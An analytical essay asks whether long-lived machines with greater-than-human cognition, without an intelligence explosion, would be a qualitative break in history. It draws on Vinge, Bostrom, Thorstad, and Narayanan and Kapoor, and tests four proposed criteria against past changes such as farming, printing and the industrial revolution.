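# Would long-lived machines with greater-than-human cognition be a qualitative break in history?

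## What is being claimed, and what is not

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which technical change, usually driven by machines more intelligent than people, breaks with the familiar course of human history. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) quotes an early use of the word, from 1958, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. He was recalling a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing an "essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Many later versions add a mechanism in which each generation of machines designs a better one, and people soon fall far behind.

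A narrower claim does not depend on the mechanism. Suppose that engineers build a machine that thinks better than any person and keeps working for decades or centuries, but that its successors improve only at an ordinary pace. According to the claim, even this would be a qualitative break, because history would then follow different rules rather than just move faster under the old ones. Steam engines multiplied muscle power and computers did the same for calculation, but people still did most of the thinking. The claim has no single founding text. Its parts come from writers who disagree with one another, and at least one of them would probably have rejected the claim as a whole.

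### Two properties and a condition

Greater-than-human cognition means performance above the best people across most intellectual work. A machine that excels at only one task does not qualify. IBM's Watson, which played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, is an example of what *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* calls "narrow AI". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word superintelligence for intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds in many fields. Wilks (2019) points out that Bostrom concedes this definition is vague. The loosest part is how far the machine must surpass people. A machine slightly better than the best chemists, lawyers and novelists at their own work is above human level, and so is one that exceeds them by as much as they exceed mice, but the narrower claim requires only the small margin.

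A machine could exceed human cognition in speed or in quality. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) used "weak superhumanity" for a mind of human quality that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that does more than think fast. He doubted that speed could replace quality, and suspected that a dog's mind could run for a thousand years without reaching one human insight.

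A machine's operating lifetime is how long it keeps working as the same system, through any repairs, copying or replacement of parts. If a bank moves an accounting program from one computer to the next for forty years, the program's operating lifetime is forty years, even though no single computer lasted ten.

A machine could have greater-than-human cognition without being long-lived, or the reverse. Vinge imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers, and guessed that it would probably "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". Each of those weeks would hold about 19,000 years of thought, but the mind would still be short-lived in outside time, which is what matters for a claim about history because laws, firms and generations run on it. In Vinge (1998), *Singularity: Vinge responds*, he considered the opposite case of uploads, human minds that run on computers. He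 remarked that if their owners did nothing but speed them up, even immortality would have consequences limited to "the compass of the original blueprint". Such a mind would last indefinitely without becoming greater than it was at the start.

The condition is that no intelligence explosion takes place. The phrase comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

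The premises don't establish that conclusion. If a machine designs a better machine, whether the improvements continue depends on how much each one contributes to the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), for decades one of the best-known advocates of the explosion idea, wrote that each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Below that rate the improvements eventually stop, but the ultraintelligent machine still exists. We can therefore suppose, without contradiction, that there is such a machine and no explosion. This is a supposition rather than a forecast, and a reader who expects an explosion can still ask what would follow if none came.

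### Why "without a singularity" is the wrong wording

Whether the case can be described as superhuman machines without a singularity depends on which meaning of "singularity" is used. Sandberg counted nine in the literature, including accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, the mere emergence of superintelligence, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and a shift to new forms of organisation.

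Superhuman machines without a singularity are possible on Good's terms, because he described a loop of machines designing better machines that might not start, but they are a contradiction on Vinge's. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," Vinge wrote in 1993, though later in the same essay he called the "intellectual runaway" its essence. Five years later, in his answers to a group of critics, he reduced his position to two points. The first was that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome of a few more years of technical progress, and the second was that its existence would bring forms of progress that are qualitatively less understandable than past advances. Neither point involves a loop, so for Vinge a world with superhuman machines would already have had its singularity, even if the machines improved slowly.

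Vinge's later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), confirms this reading. In it, strong AI never arrives. Programmers fail to exploit increasingly powerful hardware, large automation projects collapse, and demand for better chips falls so far that Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip capacity, stops. Vinge called these years the Age of Failed Dreams and sketched three futures that might follow. The first is a return to nuclear standoff between great powers. The second is a golden age, in which population declines peacefully, living standards become high everywhere, and civilisation continues for tens of thousands of years. The third, which he thought much more plausible than the golden age, is a "Wheel of Time" in which disasters knock civilisation down and survivors rebuild it.

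In that talk, Vinge discussed long lives only for people. He urged research into extending human life, arguing that someone who expects to be around in 500 years will plan for them and that a society gains from members who remember the distant past. So he took lifespan seriously as a force in history. But he had no scenario for a long-lived superhuman machine that improves slowly, and by his definition he could not have included one in a talk about the absence of the singularity. The closest match in his scheme is the "soft takeoff", which he listed in 1998 alongside the hard takeoff and the case in which nothing happens.

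Other definitions create the opposite problem by treating the singularity as the break itself. The economist Robin Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, used the word for an overwhelming departure from past trends, and expected machine intelligence to bring one more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes the singularity as a fundamental discontinuity in human history, although he means one caused by an intelligence explosion. Under these definitions, "a break without a singularity" contradicts itself, whatever the machines are like. The phrase "without an intelligence explosion" avoids both problems.

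### Superintelligence without verticality

In 1998 Hanson tried to organize a more disciplined discussion of Vinge's idea. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he asked 34 people for written comments and received 13. Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open argument followed on a mailing list. Eight of the commentators appear again in Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*.

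Bostrom's comment is the most useful for defining the claim, because it separates three things that "singularity" could mean. Verticality is change so fast that the curve of progress looks vertical. Superintelligence is the arrival of minds well above the human level. Unpredictability is the thesis that nobody can know beforehand what comes after. Vinge seemed to believe in all three together. Bostrom asked whether there would have been a singularity if the machines arrived and progress went vertical, but the future turned out to be predictable. He thought the question was purely verbal, but worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another.

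Bostrom particularly disliked defining the singularity by its unpredictability. In a 1997 mailing-list post, he objected that this makes it relative to the observer, because there would be no singularity for anyone who could make one meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, even if the expected intelligence explosion still happened (Bostrom, 1997). His 1998 comment offered some predictions. One was that the makers of a superintelligence will pass on their values to it if they avoid serious mistakes, so a good guess about who builds it also helps predict what comes afterwards.

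The case at issue is superintelligence without verticality, with unpredictability left open. A simple model in Sandberg's survey shows that this case is coherent, though the model makes the large assumption that intelligence has a single scale. Let human intelligence be a constant *X*, and let machine intelligence grow along a straight line, *Y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt*, from a starting level *a* far below *X*. The machines reach human level at *t* = (*X* − *a*)/*b* and then surpass it, without their progress ever speeding up. Sandberg calls this a linear takeover and credits the underlying idea to Yudkowsky. It would probably still look sudden, because people are poor at telling apart levels of intelligence below their own. Decades of steady gain would seem like nothing much until the line crossed the narrow band in which humans differ from one another.

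Whether superintelligence would in fact bring verticality is a separate question, and Vinge's case that it would was an analogy. Natural selection tests designs by letting animals live or die. Humans run the tests in their heads and so adapt thousands of times faster, and machines would run them faster still. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims*, took this to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking, and raised two objections. Progress accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while the human brain kept the same clock speed. Computers also became vastly faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress. The second objection now looks weaker than the first, because the computers of 1998 did hardly any of the relevant kind of thinking. Both still count against any simple law that faster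 thought produces faster progress.

Hanson also identified what was radical in Vinge's position. He wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that superhuman machines may well appear if our descendants survive and keep improving their technology for another billion years. Vinge expected them within a few decades, and a transformation of the world in the few years after that. The narrower claim does not include the prediction that the transformation would happen so quickly.

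### More's surge

Max More, a philosopher of the transhumanist movement, gave the closest early description of such a world in the same discussion. He had no doubt that machines would one day reach human level, but he questioned Vinge's claims that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically, and that everything would change within weeks once it existed.

More doubted that human-level machines would quickly lead to superintelligence. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet human cognitive scientists have not managed to build anything smarter, and he questioned why machines at the same level would do better. Faster thinking would help less than it seems, he argued, because a fast thinker still has to run experiments, wait for the results and get the cooperation of slower minds. He thought a handful of such machines would change little, while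 millions working together would bring "impressively swift improvements" without a radical discontinuity. The large gains in intelligence, he thought, might take years, decades or even centuries.

His second argument holds even if the leap in intelligence is sudden. A superintelligence that wanted to change the world would need money and other agents, such as people, companies and other machines, so it would have to work mostly at the pace of large organisations. Physical change also takes time. More noted in 1998 that firms had used computers for decades, but that productivity gains had only recently become visible, as companies reorganised their work around the machines. He also expected people to improve themselves with technology, so that a superintelligence would live among billions of augmented humans and seem less remarkable. He forecast "a Surge, not a Singularity". In 33rd Square's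 *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012), he still said that the idea of a singularity wrongly assumes that many technologies take off together at one pace, and that a surge might trail off.

Yudkowsky replied to More at once in *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), arguing that a machine with all human mental abilities would surpass humans, because it would also have a computer's speed and precision and could read and rewrite its own code. Human brains cannot do that, so the failure of human scientists to enhance themselves proves little. This is a good reply to More's first argument, but it does not address his second, which is about the world outside the machine. Yudkowsky also described the slow case in passing. He allowed that, with the right amount of limited computing power, there might be "an actual transhuman bottleneck", a machine above human level that stays stuck until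 technology advances, but he thought this unlikely.

More's comment supports the condition better than it answers the question. Nearly all his reasons concern pace. Experiments, capital and slow institutions explain why a superintelligence could not remake the world in a month, and he concluded only that the old rules would not go "overnight or even within years". They might still go over the following century, and a machine with a long operating lifetime can wait for slow institutions longer than any human reformer can. His point about augmented humans concerns the gap in intelligence that the claim depends on. If people keep up, that gap never opens, or it closes again. As the physicist Michael Nielsen observed in the same exchange, a gap in intelligence also does not by itself put machines in charge.

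### Thorstad's case against the explosion

Thorstad makes the fullest philosophical case for the condition. The hypothesis he attacks has three components: a quantity, which is the general intelligence of artificial agents; accelerating growth in that quantity through self-improvement; and a resulting discontinuity in human history. He disputes the accelerating growth. A quantity that rises by 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years takes twenty. Defenders of the hypothesis usually propose faster growth than either, and Thorstad cites a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

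Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. The first is that growth of that kind, sustained until machines exceed people as people exceed mice, is improbable on its face, so the claim needs strong evidence and not just a demonstration that such growth is possible. The second is that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised agricultural research spending by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014, although the productivity of semiconductor research dropped eighteenfold.

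The chip example can also be used to argue for an explosion. Capacity kept doubling for four decades because the industry kept adding researchers and money, and a defender of the explosion will say that machines could supply researchers without limit. Thorstad claims that defenders have not justified much confidence in an explosion, which seems right given the growth rates he quotes. He does not claim to have shown that an explosion is impossible.

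None of this applies to a machine that is superhuman and improves slowly. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that artificial agents may come close to human intelligence, and he says that diminishing returns in research are compatible with machines having cognitive advantages over people. In a note, he sets aside weaker economic claims about AI as highly contentious but deserving of serious consideration. In his own slow case, improvement is 2 percent a year. At that rate, a machine that had just matched the best people would be twice as capable 35 years later, to the extent that such a ratio means anything. That is too slow to count as an explosion, but the machine would be well above human level within a working life.

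Thorstad's example of growth that levelled off supports the same conclusion. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model projected that it would reach infinity in 2026. It is now 2026, and the projection Thorstad cites has population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. He calls the final effect on total population "relatively modest", but 11 billion is nearly seven times the 1900 figure. Growth can level off and still leave the world at an unprecedented level, so the end of acceleration does not decide whether a break has occurred. Thorstad and his opponents both assume that a discontinuity needs machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. The narrower claim is that a much smaller lead, kept for long enough, would be sufficient.

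## Choosing the criteria for a break in history

Whether a small lead in intelligence, kept for long enough, would be a break in history depends on what counts as a break. Writers on AI seldom settle this before they reach a verdict. One calls the change unprecedented because the machines will reach so many areas of life, while another calls it ordinary because firms take up new tools slowly. Both can have their facts right and still disagree, because each has picked the standard that suits their conclusion. The criteria therefore have to be chosen first, and they have to give sensible answers about changes that historians already understand.

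Under a loose criterion, every major invention is a break. López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente (2024), in *Can Transformative AI Shape a New Age for Our Civilization*, list thirteen "monumental leaps" and ask whether AI will join them. Their list starts with the control of fire, the domestication of plants and animals, the wheel and writing, and ends with the Internet, genetic engineering, nuclear energy and space exploration. AI probably belongs on such a list, but that would not make it special, because there are already thirteen entries, about half of them from the last hundred years.

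A criterion can also be so strict that nothing meets it. If a break had to be sudden, even the industrial revolution would not count, though most people in this debate treat it as the model of a break. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam power had a slower and smaller effect than scholars used to believe, and that the gains came only after 1830, as the IMF (2025) recounts. Steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to raise its productivity much, and employers had to move workers into factories before they could get the full benefit. Useful criteria should count the industrial revolution as a break without also counting most inventions.

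### What "comparable to the industrial revolution" leaves open

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky proposed a widely used benchmark on the blog of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He defined transformative AI as a possible future AI that would set off a change "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition concerns consequences, so people can apply it without deciding whether a machine is truly intelligent.

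Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, object that Karnofsky left "comparable" undefined. They find similar gaps in three other definitions. Allan Dafoe wrote of radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, without saying how large a change is radical. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe wrote of effects "as profound as the industrial revolution", which leaves the comparison undefined, as Karnofsky's wording does. Michael Horowitz placed transformative AI somewhere between a system for one narrow task and superintelligence. His definition doesn't help with greater-than-human cognition, because it stops where that begins.

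Karnofsky's two examples also differ from each other. The agricultural revolution turned hunter-gatherers into members of large settled societies, while the industrial revolution is easier to see in the statistics. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot world output and war-making capacity over four thousand years on a logarithmic scale, and both lines bend sharply upwards in the industrial period. Steady growth makes a straight line on such a scale, so the bends mean that the growth rate rose. "Comparable" could therefore describe a transition that altered how people live as much as the agricultural revolution did, even if output grew much as before. It could also describe one that matched the industrial revolution's growth but left the organisation of society recognisable.

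### Irreversible, broad and extreme

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone replace the comparison by breaking transformation down into parts, with practical irreversibility at the core. They start from Aviel Verbruggen's definition, under which a change is irreversible if its effects last a long time, if nobody could revoke it except perhaps at extreme cost, and if it makes, ruins or damages something that has no functional equivalent. Since it is very hard to be sure that a change is irreversible in theory, they ask only whether it is irreversible in practice. A change is irreversible in practice if, once it has occurred, no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it.

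A technology can become practically irreversible because people come to depend on it. Getting rid of electricity now would probably kill a great many people, since hospitals and international trade would stop working. Incentives can have the same effect. Once several states knew how to build nuclear weapons, every great power had to take them into account, whether or not it owned any.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone connect irreversibility with lock-in, where a technology becomes so widespread that switching to another is extremely difficult. They give the mild example of the QWERTY keyboard, which was patented in 1878 and is still the standard, though many people think it is poorly designed. (Writers on the far future use "lock-in" for a much more serious state, in which later generations cannot change their values, rules or rulers.) The keyboard shows why Verbruggen's last condition matters.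 QWERTY has a functional equivalent, since another layout would do the same job, so its survival is more a nuisance than a transformation.

A change that no group can reverse today might be reversed later by a group with better technology, so any judgment that a change is irreversible is provisional. For example, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that very advanced AI could undo inequalities left over from colonialism, which have long looked permanent, although it could equally entrench them.

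Their other two measures are breadth, the number of aspects of life a change affects, and extremity, its size relative to its period. Electricity changed nearly every aspect of life, while nuclear technology mostly changed warfare and energy supply. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, meaning it has many uses, is widely adopted and has large spillovers into other fields. But they say neither electricity nor the internal combustion engine alone shifted metrics of human well-being the way the industrial revolution did. They use the three measures to define three levels.

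| Level | What the change involves | Historical analogue | Possible AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare | AI-driven surveillance; drone swarms |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life, with a general rise in productivity as a key sign | Electricity; the internal combustion engine | Automated decision-making; computers that people operate by ordinary language |
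| Radically transformative | The same, plus radical change in the measures of human progress and well-being, or the reversal of trends that had seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that can do most economically relevant tasks |

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank the levels on a single scale because they assume, for convenience, that breadth and extremity rise together. They admit that exceptions may exist. Nuclear weapons seem to be one, since their effect was narrow but extreme, and no level on the scale fits that combination. Machines that took over military command and nothing else could be another, because ordinary life might go on unchanged until they used that power. It is safer to judge breadth and extremity separately.

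Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has ever brought about change on the scale of their top level by itself. They attribute such change to clusters of technologies interacting with other social factors. They think AI may be unusual because it is an underlying method that yields a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robotics. They also consider it plausible that AI could reach the top level without fully human-level intelligence. Their levels therefore measure a technology's effect on society, regardless of what kind of technology it is. A superhuman machine used only for weather forecasts could fail to reach even the lowest level, while a large collection of mediocre programs might reach the highest.

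### Difference in kind

Part of the claim is that the machines themselves would differ fundamentally from every earlier technology. A machine could cause an irreversible, broad and extreme change simply by being cheap, but that would not make it fundamentally different, because there have been cheap machines before. The fourth criterion is therefore that the technology differs in kind, meaning that it has a property no earlier technology had in any degree, and that this property explains why the outcome changed.

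The words "in any degree" rule out mere improvement. A jet is much faster than a stagecoach, but a stagecoach also has speed. The demand for an explanation rules out novelty that makes no difference. A neon tube glows in a way that no earlier lamp did, but its glow did not start a new age. One way to apply the second half of the test is to imagine removing the property and keeping everything else. If superhuman machines doubled a country's output, but the same number of cheap machines with average human abilities would have doubled it too, then superhuman cognition does not explain the doubling.

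Historians of the industrial revolution use a related idea. Joel Mokyr, whom Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote, described the revolution as "a phase transition in economic history" that left the old parameters invalid. The image comes from physics, where water can cool steadily and still freeze at a particular temperature. On this view, the economy began to behave differently. Earlier societies had bursts of growth, which Jack Goldstone calls efflorescences, but the growth that began in Britain between the mid-eighteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries sustained itself and has continued to the present.

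Robert Ayres divides the past more finely, counting five technological transformations since 1770, each driven by a cluster of inventions, with the latest beginning in the 1980s. If all five are breaks, the rules of history change about every fifty years, and the problem of loose criteria returns. Mokyr's standard is stricter because it requires a lasting change in how the economy behaves, not just a burst of inventions.

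But a phase transition does not require a new property. Ice consists of the same molecules as water, and an economy might behave differently once an old property passes some threshold. So history could break in Mokyr's sense even if the machines failed the test of difference in kind. They would then be more like earlier technologies than the claim allows, although their effects might still be immense.

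The result of the test can also depend on how someone describes the property. The Substack writer oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that earlier technologies complemented human thinking while AI emulates it, and that AI is the first technology able to act on the world with a mind of its own. Under that description, AI has no precedent. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* instead describes AI as a new way for a society to store, reorganise and transmit information, so its precedents include writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Both descriptions may be accurate, so the choice should depend on which one accounts for the outcome. If AI changed society mainly by letting people share what other people know, the second description is the relevant one, and the property is old. The first has the better case if society changed because machines reached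 conclusions that no person or organisation could have reached.

A property of a machine can help explain a historical change even when human decisions are also part of the explanation. Factory owners, for example, had to rebuild their production lines before electric power was of much use to them, but they would have had no reason to rebuild without it. Many scholars of technology would object to the word "explains". According to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History*, describing AI as an independent force acting on people goes against the reigning view among specialists, but the criterion does not require a machine that acts alone.

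### The argument from slow diffusion

Long-lived machines with greater-than-human cognition might be remarkable without being a qualitative break in history. The most influential case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" to mean that it is a tool people can and should keep under control, that earlier technological revolutions are a good guide to how it will spread, and that its effects on society will be continuous with the past. Their use of the term includes technologies with large effects, such as electricity and the internet.

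Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows, and it may require new laws, new norms and differently organised firms. Narayanan's World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example for each step of a similar sequence: language models, an AI code editor, individuals creating simple apps with AI, and extreme personalisation.

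Each stage can only move so fast, and faster invention does little to speed up the later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make a similar complaint about AI forecasts in a passage that beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) reproduces. They say some writers treat advanced AI as a kind of alchemy that will dissolve human institutions, when they should treat it as technology.

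Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are mostly from 2024 and 2025. According to a survey in their original essay, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. According to their guide, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on a given day almost a year after those models came out. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. They conclude that "deployment is not diffusion", because hundreds of millions of people can have access to a capability that hardly any of them use.

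Those numbers are old for such a fast-moving field, and oliviahelens objects that a survey of adults leaves out use by businesses through programming interfaces and probably misses the heaviest users. But the argument does not depend on the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because the obstacles lie outside the machines, in regulation, habits and the structure of organisations. A machine would not remove these obstacles by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor told readers not to become more sympathetic to their view because GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, had disappointed people, or less sympathetic because of the next breakthrough.

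Narayanan and Kapoor would also question the idea of greater-than-human cognition, since they regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They predict that machines will not meaningfully outperform trained people at political forecasting or at persuading people against their own interests. Someone could reject this argument about minds and still accept everything they write about diffusion.

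Crafts's work on steam supports the claim that AI will diffuse slowly, since steam took decades to show up in productivity. But the industrial revolution was still a break in history, so slow diffusion cannot disqualify AI from being one.

### Whether gradual change can be different in kind

oliviahelens turns this into a general objection. On her reading, Narayanan and Kapoor move from "the effects will arrive gradually" to "AI is continuous with past technologies" and then to "AI is normal", and neither step follows. A transformation "can be slow and still be categorically different", she writes, and slow institutions tell us about the institutions, not about what they are adopting. She grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong if the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Her own question is whether AI might change what it means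 to be human more than any earlier technology did.

She also objects to the comparison with electricity. Electricity may show that general-purpose technologies take a long time to reshape an economy, but whether AI belongs in that class is the point in dispute. She argues that if forecasters may always infer continuity from failed predictions of a break, they could never accept that any change was greater than all those before it. Her logic is correct, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not need to claim that this inference is always valid. Many failed predictions of a break are a reason to ask for strong evidence before believing the next one.

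An anonymous forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, develops the point using one of Narayanan's own examples. According to the post, he imagined in an interview that chief executives would leave most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. The post calls "normal" a strange word for this. When machines replaced muscle during the industrial revolution, people moved into work that needed their brains, and it is unclear what they would move into once machines did that work too. A commenter replied that executives might rely on many narrow tools, each good at one thing, without any of them having general intelligence. In that case the change could be just as broad, but general intelligence would not explain it.

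A change in kind can happen quickly or slowly, just as water freezes whether it cools in a minute or over a winter. So the objection works against anyone who argues that no break is coming only because AI will spread slowly. It does not show that AI is different in kind, which oliviahelens mostly asserts. For that, she would need to show that emulating thought changes how society works in a way that better tools of a familiar sort would not.

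The pace of a change affects whether it becomes irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that a long chain of events connects a new capability with its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. A slow change gives them more chances to intervene but doesn't guarantee that they will. A change can also become irreversible even if each step could have been reversed at the time. Each household that connected to the electricity supply could have disconnected the next year, but a whole country can't disconnect now.

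Narayanan and Kapoor have answered some of this. They write in the guide that normal "doesn't mean mundane or predictable", and that they never meant to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They consider their thesis so weak that it is almost a tautology. They also limit how far ahead it reaches, arguing that someone at the start of the industrial revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have foreseen electricity or computers. They write "We do not know" about what follows the world they describe. A machine with a long operating lifetime matters most over those later decades and centuries, which their argument about diffusion does not cover. Their conflict with the claim therefore lies in their doubts about superintelligence.

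### Philosophies of history

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the two sides may disagree less about machines than about how history works. They support this by dividing the participants into transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who doubt it, with a strong and a weak form of each. Strong transformationalists such as Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil consider the change inevitable, while weak ones such as Bostrom consider it likely. Weak sceptics also make long-range forecasts but fit different curves to the past. Strong sceptics think such forecasts are meaningless or a poor use of effort. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for instance, deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to the next ten years.

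According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, knowingly or not. Can a non-biological intelligence exist, and could we recognise it? Over what time span is it reasonable to make predictions about technology? Will innovation outpace the bottlenecks that hold it back, keep pace with them, or fall behind? They argue that none of the answers can be proved scientifically.

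Their examples make the thesis persuasive. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, the most persistent critic of Kurzweil's exponential curves, prefers S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off. In 2005 he fitted one to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at about 72 percent, but in the United States it is now about 92 percent. Kurzweil, who drew on Modis's data, says he and Modis disagree only about how long the curves take to level off.

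The last two examples also show that Fisher and Severini go somewhat too far, because evidence can make a philosophy of history much harder to hold even if it may never prove one. Adams and Modis each made a numerical prediction that turned out to be wrong. Economists have also measured whether research is becoming less productive, and the result bears directly on the race between innovations and bottlenecks.

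Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the dispute is between worldviews. They contrast their own with that of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, who believe that superintelligence may be close. When Kokotajlo's group asks what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to answer, because they think detailed scenarios make sense only to people who already share the other view. This is a practical example of the question about time spans. Even so, the two groups were working on a joint statement of what they agree on, and Narayanan and Kapoor have taken part in efforts to find indicators that could help decide between the two worldviews. They also aim to turn a leaderboard for AI agents into a warning system that reports when agents cross thresholds of ability. They say that crossing a threshold would be necessary for a large effect on the world,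 but not always sufficient.

Shared criteria can narrow the disagreement further, partly because the claim is conditional. It assumes that machines with greater-than-human cognition exist and that no intelligence explosion follows, so a sceptic can consider it without granting that either is likely. This removes the question about non-biological intelligence and much of the question about innovation. Time spans remain in dispute, so any verdict on irreversibility or extremity should say which decades it covers. The criteria also divide the dispute over the word "break" into questions that people can investigate separately. For example, people who disagree about the direction of history can still find out whether a hospital could run without its machines. Difference in kind will be the hardest criterion to agree on, because people can describe the same machine in more than one way.

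The full claim is true only if the answer to all four questions below is yes. If the answer is yes to only the first three, machines of a broadly familiar sort would cause another upheaval on the scale of the industrial revolution.

1. Is the change irreversible? Once it had happened, could any motivated group undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available?
2. Is it broad? Would it reach most of the important aspects of life, or only a few domains?
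3. Is it extreme? Would the measures of human progress and well-being shift as sharply as they did in the industrial revolution?
4. Is it different in kind? Would the machines have a property that no earlier technology had in any degree, and would that property itself explain the changed outcome?

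## Checking the criteria against past changes

Historians know how earlier technologies turned out, so past cases can show whether the four criteria give sensible answers. The table applies the criteria to six changes, from farming to computers.

| Change | Irreversible? | Broad? | Extreme? | Different in kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Yes. Farmers came to outnumber the people that hunting and gathering could feed. | Yes. It changed diet, work, settlement, property and government. | Yes for population and total output. Individual living standards fell. | Probably. People made food instead of finding it, although foragers already tended some wild plants. |
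| Printing | Yes. Too many towns had presses for any ruler to suppress them all. | Partly. It changed religion, scholarship and government, but most people could not read for centuries afterwards. | No. World incomes and lifespans hardly rose in the next three centuries. | No. Scribes already copied texts, and presses copied them faster and more cheaply. |
| Industrial revolution | Yes. Today's population could not live on pre-industrial farming and transport. | Yes. It changed work, cities, health, war and family life. | Yes. By 2000, world life expectancy had more than doubled and income per person had risen more than thirtyfold. | Doubtful. Steam engines turned heat into motion, but so did an ancient device, and no one machine explains the outcome. |
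| Electricity | Yes. Hospitals and trade would fail without it. | Yes. It changed homes, factories and communication. | Not on its own. | Doubtful. It carried power over long distances, but shafts and belts already carried it over short ones. |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes. States cannot unlearn how to build them. | No. They mainly changed war and diplomacy. | Yes within war, no elsewhere. | Partly. The source of energy was new, but deterrence depends on destructive power, which older bombs had to a lesser degree. |
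| Computers | Yes. Banks, airlines and governments could not go back to paper without enormous loss. | Yes. They reach most kinds of work and much of private life. | Not so far. No measure has bent as sharply as in the industrial revolution. | Arguably. One machine can carry out any procedure that someone can write down exactly. |

Every change in the table passes the first test, so irreversibility alone does little to distinguish a break in history from an important invention. The printing press was irreversible too, so showing that nobody could get rid of superhuman machines would not be enough to show that they are a qualitative break.

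Nuclear weapons split the criteria most clearly, because the change they brought is irreversible but narrow. These scores describe what has happened so far. A large nuclear war would have broad and extreme effects within days, so a technology's past effects may be a poor guide to what it could do.

Computers have a better claim to novelty than the industrial revolution, although the industrial revolution had by far the larger effect. Computers can follow any written procedure, which helps explain why the same kind of machine runs payrolls, telephone exchanges and weather forecasts. Looms that read patterns from punched cards had a limited form of this ability, so a strict reader could still mark computers down for novelty, but not below the industrial revolution.

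Of the six past changes, only farming and the industrial revolution, the two cases at Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's top level, meet the first three criteria. Only farming comes close to meeting all four. The full claim about superhuman machines is therefore that they would meet a standard that even the industrial revolution may not have met.

### Measuring development and well-being

The scores for extremity depend on estimates that go back thousands of years. The historian Ian Morris made one set to find out when the West moved ahead of the East. His *Social Development* (2010) scores how well societies could understand and control their surroundings and get things done, from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE. It uses the same four traits as his book *The Measure of Civilization*: energy capture per person, organisation, information technology and war-making capacity.

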